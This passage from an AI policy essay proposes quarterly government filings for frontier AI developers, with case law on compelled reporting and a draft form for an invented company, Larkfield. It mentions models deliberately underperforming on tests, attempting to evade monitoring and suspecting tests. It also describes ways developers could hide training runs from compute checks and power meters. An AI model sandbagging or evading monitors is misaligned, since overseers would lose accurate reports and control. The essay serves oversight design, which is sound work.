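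Americans for Responsible Innovation prefers auditable figures, which would guard against invented numbers. But the hourly click does happen and would leave a record, so an audit wouldn't catch it. Requiring the company to also report how long each approval took would help more, because a median of two seconds would show that the approvals involved little or no review.

Unpredictable questions are another defense. The Commerce proposal's lack of a complete form, which looks like a defect in the table, would have made the filing harder to prepare for, as surprise call dates once did for banks. Regulators could combine a fixed core, which shows trends, with a few questions that change each quarter. They could also use the figures mainly to decide where to send examiners, since a company has less reason to distort a number that leads to a conversation than one that automatically stops a training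 run.

Some measures will lose their meaning even if companies report them honestly. The EU code suggests that developers tell the AI Office if a model's written reasoning has become harder for people to read, because officials may be relying on safeguards that monitor it. A quarterly form would need a similar question. Otherwise, a company could keep reporting a monitoring rate of 100% even as the reasoning became harder to interpret.

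### Can the government compel these reports?

US agencies have broad power to demand information from companies. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an order to file reports with the Federal Trade Commission. The Court held that such a demand is lawful if it falls within the agency's authority, is not too indefinite and seeks reasonably relevant information.

The First Amendment is a harder obstacle, because it limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to suppress it. The most lenient test for compelled speech comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Under that test, governments can usually require a company to make "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements about its own services if the requirement is justified and not unduly burdensome. In that case, the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised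 that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost to add that they might still owe court costs. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply the test to a California law that made some pregnancy centers opposed to abortion post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion.

Several appeals court decisions come closer to AI reporting:

- In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), companies could not be forced to declare that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", a phrase about minerals that fund armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The court left most of the reporting rule in place.
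- *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that made large social media companies report to the attorney general twice a year. The court blocked the parts that required them to explain how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation.
- *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The businesses would have given these assessments only to the attorney general, who had to keep them confidential.

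None of these cases involved AI safety, and the two 2024 decisions depended partly on the state's interest in what users could say or see online. They still suggest that a requirement to report figures is more likely to survive a legal challenge than a requirement to report opinions. A developer would find it hard to argue that the number of operations its chips performed is controversial. It would have a better case against a duty to state how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe. SB 53 requires summaries of assessments that a company has already made, so its loose wording may help it in court even though it makes the reports less informative. The FRONTIER Act is more open to challenge because it arguably requires a new assessment every quarter.

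Confidential filing helps the government defend a reporting rule against a First Amendment challenge, though it doesn't guarantee that the rule will survive. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an appeals court rejected an investment adviser's First Amendment objection to giving the SEC a report of its holdings, stressing that the agency was the only audience. Publication could also lead to property claims. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the government may owe compensation if it reveals trade secrets it had promised to protect, so a regulator should decide which items it will publish before it collects them.

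Reporting rules can be harder to defend in court when the government doesn't use the information it collects. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the foundation, which later opposed the Commerce proposal, defeated California's donor-list requirement partly because the state had hardly ever used the lists to start an investigation. That decision protected donors' freedom of association, which a compute total doesn't threaten, so courts may not demand as much of an AI filing. But SB 53 doesn't require anyone to review the quarterly summaries, which would weaken California's defense of them.

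## A draft quarterly filing for a frontier developer

Neither California's law nor the FRONTIER Act sets out a detailed form. The form below illustrates what a complete one might contain. No government uses it, and the developer, Larkfield, and all its figures are invented. Larkfield has 100,000 AI chips, sells access to its models and has just finished training a new one, L-7. Its filing covers the 90 days from January to March 2027 and is due on April 30.

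The form has seven schedules and 31 lines. Nearly every line requires a number, a date or a list, which officials can compare between quarters. A company with nothing to report on a line has to write "none".

### Schedule 1: control and access

| Line and unit | Larkfield's answer | Why officials would want it | Who already asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Owners of 5% or more (names, %) | Founder 31%, two funds 22% and 9% | They could direct how the company uses its models | FRONTIER Act, at registration |
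| 1.2 Organizations that hold the weights of the strongest model (names) | Larkfield and its cloud provider | Each copy is another target for thieves | 2023 executive order |
| 1.3 People who can use that model, by version (number) | 2,400 with safeguards, 150 without | Misuse is easier without safeguards | No law |
| 1.4 People who can change agents' permissions or delete their logs (number, and how many can act alone) | 14, of whom 3 can act alone | They could hide what an agent did | No law |

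Officials would probably ask first about the three people in line 1.4, because only they could remove the record an employee would leave by misusing L-7. If the number of people on that line rose from three to eight, officials would have reason to call the developer, even if nothing else in the filing had changed.

### Schedule 2: compute

| Line and unit | Larkfield's answer | Why officials would want it | Who already asks |
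|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 Average number of chips | 20,000 owned, 80,000 rented | It limits everything else the company can do | 2023 executive order, for large clusters |
| 2.2 Chip-hours available | 216 million | They can compare it with cloud invoices | No law |
| 2.3 Measured utilization (% of top speed) | 40% | It converts chip-hours into operations | No law |
| 2.4 Operations for training, experiments, internal use and customers | 1.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 × 10^26 | It shows where the company is putting its effort | Chan and colleagues, in similar categories |
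| 2.5 The same figures for each cluster of at least 10,000 chips | Two clusters, shown below | A large hidden run is easier to spot in one cluster | No law |

Each chip has a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, and 90 days contain 7,776,000 seconds. At 40% utilization, Larkfield's chips should have performed:

100,000 × 10^15 × 7,776,000 × 0.40 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

The uses it reports add up to only 2.6 × 10^26. In units of 10^26 operations, its two clusters look like this:

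| | Rented cluster | Owned cluster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capacity used** | **2.49** | **0.62** | **3.11** |
| Training | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Experiments | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Internal use | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Customers | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **Reported uses** | **2.00** | **0.60** | **2.60** |
| **Missing** | **0.49** | **0.02** | **0.51** |

An edit check that tolerates a 5% difference would flag the missing 16%. Nearly all of it is in the rented cluster, where Larkfield trained L-7.

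This check works only if the two totals come from different records. Larkfield should take its utilization from counters on the chips and its uses from the records of the jobs it ran. If it calculated utilization from the reported uses, it would get 33%, and the totals would always match. Officials couldn't easily tell that 33% was wrong. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that utilization ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and how well engineers have matched the two.

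#### Why 16% might be missing

| Possible explanation | Innocent or troubling | What an examiner would check |
|---|---|---|
| The chips repeated calculations during training | Innocent | Training code and chip counters |
| Utilization was really about 33% | Innocent, if it was a mistake | Chip counters and electricity use |
| Larkfield abandoned a run and left it out | Innocent, if it was an oversight | Job records |
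| Another company used some of the chips | Innocent | Contracts and payments |
| Larkfield trained a model it hasn't listed | Troubling | Stored copies of weights, and weeks of heavy traffic between chips |
| Agents did more internal work than it reported | Troubling | Agent logs |

The first explanation could easily account for the whole gap. Chips often repeat calculations during training because that takes less memory than storing the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer that declares a run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. At that ratio, training L-7 would have taken an extra 0.6 × 10^26 operations, which is more than the gap.

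The troubling explanations also fit the figures. An unlisted training run of 5.1 × 10^25 operations would be about half the usual US threshold but five times the EU's, and it could pass the US threshold if it continued for another quarter. If agents used all the missing operations, internal use would be 26% of the total instead of 10%.

For ambiguous findings like this, Baker and colleagues recommend first asking for clarification. If the answer is unsatisfactory, officials can investigate the particular cluster, then ask for more intrusive access, such as access to code. In an extreme case, they might demand that the company switch off its chips during the investigation.

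Suppose Larkfield replies that repeated calculations account for 0.36 × 10^26 operations and a run it abandoned in February accounts for another 0.11. That leaves 0.04 unexplained, or about 1%. The answer is reassuring, but the abandoned run was large enough to belong in Schedule 3, so Larkfield has to amend its filing. The answer also shows that line 2.4 should have separate figures with and without repeated calculations.

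#### The same check at a real developer

Larkfield is small. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used computing capacity equal to 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips. If a developer of that size couldn't explain 1% of its computing for a quarter, the same share as Larkfield, the unexplained amount would be about 1.1 × 10^26 operations, assuming 40% utilization and counting 8-bit operations. That would be enough to hide a training run above the US threshold.

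The figures for individual clusters are therefore more important than the company total. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 16,000 H100s for the whole quarter, which is less than 1% of OpenAI's estimated capacity but about 80% of a 20,000-chip cluster. Cluster figures make a run harder to hide, but a developer could still hide one by splitting it between several smaller data centers, a possibility that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also raises.

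### How well outsiders can check the compute figures

Chip purchase records are a poor check on an individual developer. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips, so a list of buyers would mostly consist of their cloud providers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also puts a significant minority of the world's AI chips under "Other". Purchase records might confirm Larkfield's 20,000 owned chips, but they wouldn't show who rented the other 80,000.

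Epoch AI therefore estimates developers' capacity mainly from disclosed electrical power, financial filings and reported spending. Its median estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025 is the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s, with a 90% range from 842,000 to 1.72 million. An equally uncertain estimate of Larkfield's 100,000 chips would range from about 71,000 to 144,000, so outsiders would not notice if 16,000 were missing. Of the five developers Epoch AI covers, only SpaceXAI has a range narrow enough to reveal a gap of that size.

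Different kinds of evidence can also conflict. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, but an OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have had cheaper chips or added most of its capacity late in the year. Estimates also depend on whether they count the computing a cloud company uses to run a developer's model for the cloud company's own customers, which can change the developer's total by 10% to 25%. A form could list this computing on a separate line, because the developer may not be able to redirect those chips to research.

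Cloud records are much better evidence. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) explains that providers already record which hardware each customer uses and for how long, since they bill for it, and that customers can alter these records only with great difficulty, if at all. Larkfield's provider could confirm 172.8 million chip-hours, or 80% of the total. It could probably also distinguish a large training run from a model serving customers from power use and the traffic between machines, though a customer could disguise the work with some loss of performance. Providers can't normally see a customer's code or data, so Larkfield's provider couldn't confirm which model Larkfield was training.

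Invoices don't help with the cluster Larkfield owns. They are also weaker evidence for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab, whose parent companies own large numbers of chips, because the provider and the customer belong to the same company.

The remaining clue is data centers' power capacity, which Epoch AI estimates by counting cooling units in satellite images and reading building permits. Where another figure was available for comparison, its cooling-based estimates were 77% to 118% of that figure. But in December 2026 its database covered only about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Epoch often couldn't determine who was using a site.

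A power meter on the site could provide more information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. But training has a regular cycle in which, about once a second, the chips switch from intense calculation to exchanging results and the power falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to track that cycle even as it drifts. In simulated five-minute readings, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that operators weren't hiding, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

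Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding a training run. The most effective was to vary the amount of work in each step drastically, which hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute readings. Over a full day, the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, models trained this way also needed roughly two to four times as much compute to reach the same performance.

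These results are promising for a case like Larkfield's owned cluster, which supposedly only served customers. But the power readings were simulated, and any other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger the alarm. Regulators should test the method at real data centers before relying on it. A meter would be less useful in the rented cluster, because Larkfield openly trains models there and the rhythm wouldn't reveal which model it was training.

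### Schedule 3: training runs

| Line and unit | Larkfield's answer | Why officials would want it | Who already asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Runs of at least 10^25 operations, including abandoned ones (dates, status) | L-7, January 4 to March 20, finished | A model can be useful or dangerous without being for sale | Commerce proposal, above 10^26 |
| 3.2 Operations, including every stage and any earlier model it builds on | 1.2 × 10^26 | Developers can't avoid a threshold by dividing a run into stages | EU technical file, on request; McKernon and colleagues, for a registry |
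| 3.3 Runs planned for the next six months (start date, operations) | One, in June, of 2 × 10^26 | Officials can ask about security before there are weights to steal | Commerce proposal; Kolt and colleagues |
| 3.4 Differences from the last filing's plans (operations, days, reasons) | L-7 used 20% more compute than planned | A surprise may show that the last filing was misleading | No law |

A second edit check compares Schedule 3 with Schedule 2. L-7's 1.2 × 10^26 operations match the training total in line 2.4, so the original filing passes. When Larkfield adds the abandoned run to Schedule 3, it must also raise the training total in Schedule 2 by the run's 0.11 × 10^26 operations.

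### Schedule 4: evaluations

| Line and unit | Why officials would want it | Who already asks |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 Tests in each risk area (number, or "none") | A company can't look safer by staying silent about what it didn't test | No law |
| 4.2 Scores for this model, the previous one and human experts (% of tasks) | They reveal a sudden jump | Commerce proposal and EU model report, without this comparison |
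| 4.3 Version, safeguards, attempts per task and computing per attempt | The same model can score very differently in different conditions | EU technical file, in part |
| 4.4 Outside testers' time, access and source of payment (hours, description) | They show how independent and thorough the testing was | California's transparency report, in part |
| 4.5 Tests in which the model appeared to suspect a test (%) | Its behavior may be different in ordinary use | No law |

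A bad entry for L-7's hacking tests might read:

> Internal and external experts tested L-7's cyber capabilities. Its performance was in line with expectations, and we consider the remaining risk acceptable.

A good entry about the same tests might read:

> From March 21 to 27, we tested the final version of L-7, with its safeguards off, on 40 simulated break-ins to company networks. It completed 22 on the first attempt and 29 within ten attempts, using up to 3 million tokens per attempt. Our previous model completed 12 and 17 under the same conditions. Human experts completed 31. We paid two outside testers, who spent a total of 80 hours with the same version. In four of the 40 tasks, L-7's reasoning included a statement that the task might be a test. We have not tested whether L-7 would sabotage research.

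The good entry shows that L-7's first-attempt score rose from 30% to 55%, and that with ten attempts it nearly matched the experts. Larkfield may well have expected that, so the bad entry could be truthful. The last sentence of the good entry also raises an obvious question for officials, since Larkfield's researchers are already working with L-7.

### Schedule 5: internal use

| Line and unit | Why officials would want it | Who already asks |
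|---|---|---|
| 5.1 First day staff used each unreleased model (date) | They can see whether use began before testing finished | No law |
| 5.2 Assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use (number and results, or "none") | They can tell a safe company from one that didn't look | California and the FRONTIER Act, in part |
| 5.3 What agents may do without approval, and exceptions (list, number) | Written limits mean little if managers often waive them | Chan and colleagues |
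| 5.4 Agent sessions that the company monitored (%) | Incidents in the rest may go unnoticed | No law |
| 5.5 Agents' code changes that people reviewed, and time spent (%, hours) | They show whether people can keep up | Americans for Responsible Innovation, in part |

Here is a bad entry:

> Employees use our latest models to improve their productivity, with appropriate human oversight.

Here is a good one:

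> Staff first used L-7 on March 21. During the quarter, agents running on all our models made 90,000 code changes, and people spent 1,800 hours reviewing 18,000 of them. Agents may change experimental code without approval, but not production code or monitoring software. Staff requested 11 exceptions and managers granted nine. We monitored 97% of agent sessions. The other 3% belonged to the 150 researchers who use models without safeguards. We did not assess catastrophic risk from internal use.

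From the good entry, officials can calculate that people reviewed 20% of the changes and spent an average of six minutes on each. They can also see that managers approved most exceptions and that nobody monitored the people with access to the least restricted models. They have to compare lines 4.3 and 5.1 to see that staff began using L-7 on the day its hacking tests started, six days before the tests finished.

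California's law might not have required Larkfield to admit that it made no assessment.

### Schedule 6: incidents and near misses

| Line and unit | Larkfield's answer | Why officials would want it | Who already asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 Events of each listed type (number) | Unauthorized internet access 6; administrator control 1; entry to another organization's systems 0; attempts to evade monitoring 2; theft of weights 0 | A rise may come before a serious accident | California and the FRONTIER Act, for some types; Kolt and colleagues, for near misses |
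| 6.2 When each event happened and when the company discovered it (dates) | Typical delay 3 days, longest 63 | Long delays suggest weak monitoring | No law |
| 6.3 Events added to earlier quarters (number) | 2 | It shows how incomplete the last filing was | No law |
| 6.4 Staged misbehavior that monitoring caught (% of attempts) | 70% of 50 | It helps officials interpret a low count | Chan and colleagues |

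Line 6.1 counts only events that a company can identify without judging how serious they were. Chan and colleagues would add judgments about each attempt to evade monitoring, such as what the model seemed to be trying to do. Those judgments are useful in a follow-up conversation but too subjective to count.

### Schedule 7: AI research automation

| Line and unit | Larkfield's answer | Why officials would want it | Who already asks |
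|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 Internal-use operations by agents working without direction (%) | 60% | It is the most direct sign that agents are taking over research | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| 7.2 Internal use divided by customer use (ratio, from line 2.4) | 0.5 | It helps separate automation from company growth | Chan and colleagues |
| 7.3 Major decisions in which managers adopted an AI recommendation almost unchanged (number) | 5 of 14 | Agents may be setting the direction of research | Chan and colleagues |
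| 7.4 Computing as a share of research spending (%) | 69%, or $330 million of $480 million | A rising share may mean that AI is replacing staff | Chan and colleagues |

Line 7.2 requires no extra work from Larkfield, since software can calculate it from Schedule 2. Line 7.4 should also be easy. Chan and colleagues point out that companies already track research spending for tax purposes, and that standard tax definitions could make the figures comparable. Line 7.3 will take more work because someone has to define "major decision". The regulator could start with three kinds: launching a training run above 10^25 operations, moving more than 5% of the company's compute between teams, and releasing a model.

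### What to publish and what to report at once

Larkfield would send the regulator its full filing. The public would see some items, and others would appear only in combined figures for the industry.

| Schedule | Public | Combined figures only | Confidential | Separate event report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Control | Major owners | None | Access and log controls | Change of control or a new holder of the weights, within 7 days |
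| 2. Compute | Total chips, in broad bands | Operations by use | Each company's division of compute, and cluster figures | None |
| 3. Training runs | Finished runs, once the model is on sale | Number of planned runs | Plans and unreleased models | New run above 10^26 operations that was not in the last filing, before it starts |
| 4. Evaluations | Which risk areas the company tested | None | Scores and conditions, until release | Large jump in a dangerous ability, within 7 days |
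| 5. Internal use | Whether the company assessed the risk; share of changes reviewed | None | Detailed permissions and gaps in monitoring | None |
| 6. Incidents | Counts by type, one quarter late, with the share of sessions monitored | Detection rates | Details that could help an attacker | Any event listed in line 6.1, within 72 hours |
| 7. Automation | None | All four lines | Each company's figures | Rise of 10 percentage points in line 7.1 since the last filing, within 4 business days |

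An item belongs in the public column if outsiders can use it and a thief or competitor would learn little from it. Chip counts reported in broad bands meet this test because Epoch AI already publishes estimates. The way a company divides its compute does not meet it, and according to Chan and colleagues, many developers stopped disclosing even their pretraining compute in 2024.

Averages would hide an unusual company, so the regulator could publish counts instead. For example, it might report that one of five developers devoted more than 30% of its compute to internal use. The public would then know that one developer was far ahead of the rest. Competitors might guess which one, but they wouldn't learn its exact figure.

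Incident counts would appear with the share of sessions monitored, so that readers don't mistake a company that barely looked for a safe one.

The event reports cover changes for which waiting up to four months would be too long. Figures that are mainly useful as trends, such as the share of spending that goes to computing, can be left to the quarterly filing.

### Who signs, and how the form changes

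Larkfield's chief financial officer would sign Schedules 2 and 3 and line 7.4, because the finance department can compare chip-hours and spending with invoices. The executive responsible for risk, who shouldn't also run research, would sign the rest. Two directors, at least one from outside management, would attest to the whole filing. All four would declare that they had asked the heads of the relevant teams whether anything was missing. The company would keep the signed copy and the underlying records for five years.

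Some lines in the filing will become outdated, starting with scores on tests that models have nearly mastered. The regulator could replace a test when two developers score above 90%, but require developers to report results on both the old and new tests for two quarters. If one model scores 96% on the old test and 35% on the new one, and its successor scores 97% and 60%, officials can see progress that the old test no longer measures.

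The unit of compute may also need revision. Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations because, as far as it knows, most frontier training uses 8-bit numbers, but it expects developers to run finished models in shorter formats, such as 4-bit. Chips can often perform more operations per second in a shorter format, so a company could report a large increase in compute without using more chips. Chip-hours would not change, which is another reason to collect them.

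Bank regulators took almost a year to add two lines to the call report in 2026. An AI form would need to change faster. Congress could put the seven schedules in the law and let the regulator revise their lines once a year with 60 days' notice and add up to three temporary questions each quarter. When a definition changed, companies would restate the previous four quarters if they still had the data, so that readers wouldn't mistake the new definition for a trend.

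### What the form could not reveal

Larkfield can't report an ability it never tested for or an incident it never noticed. If L-7 deliberately performs badly in its tests, an honest company will report low scores and its officers will sign them in good faith. The form also can't show whether a six-minute review was careful.

A deliberate lie is harder to catch if the company keeps its figures consistent. Suppose Larkfield used its owned cluster mainly to train a secret model. The secret run used 0.5 × 10^26 operations and customers used 0.1 × 10^26, but Larkfield reports all 0.6 × 10^26 as customer use. The total still matches the cluster's capacity, no cloud invoice contradicts it, and the report passes every edit check. Software immediately flagged the earlier gap, which was mostly repeated calculations, but this false report would leave no gap to flag.

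An examiner might notice that sales were low for the amount of customer use reported, although Larkfield could say it had cut prices or given free access. A power meter might detect the pattern of electricity use typical of training. Officials could also try to rerun a sample of the supposed customer work, but Baker and colleagues warn that a company could overstate its computing by claiming to have run the same work more times than it did.

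Employees would be the best hope of catching a lie. Baker and colleagues point out that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people, including the staff who manage the computers. They suggest that officials routinely meet relevant employees in private, so the company can't tell who has spoken up, and let those employees check the declarations about their own work. An engineer at the owned cluster would know that it hadn't spent the quarter serving customers. This would fail if only a small, loyal group knew about the secret run. That group could shrink as agents take over more of the engineering, so a lie may be easiest to hide at the companies that have automated the most research.
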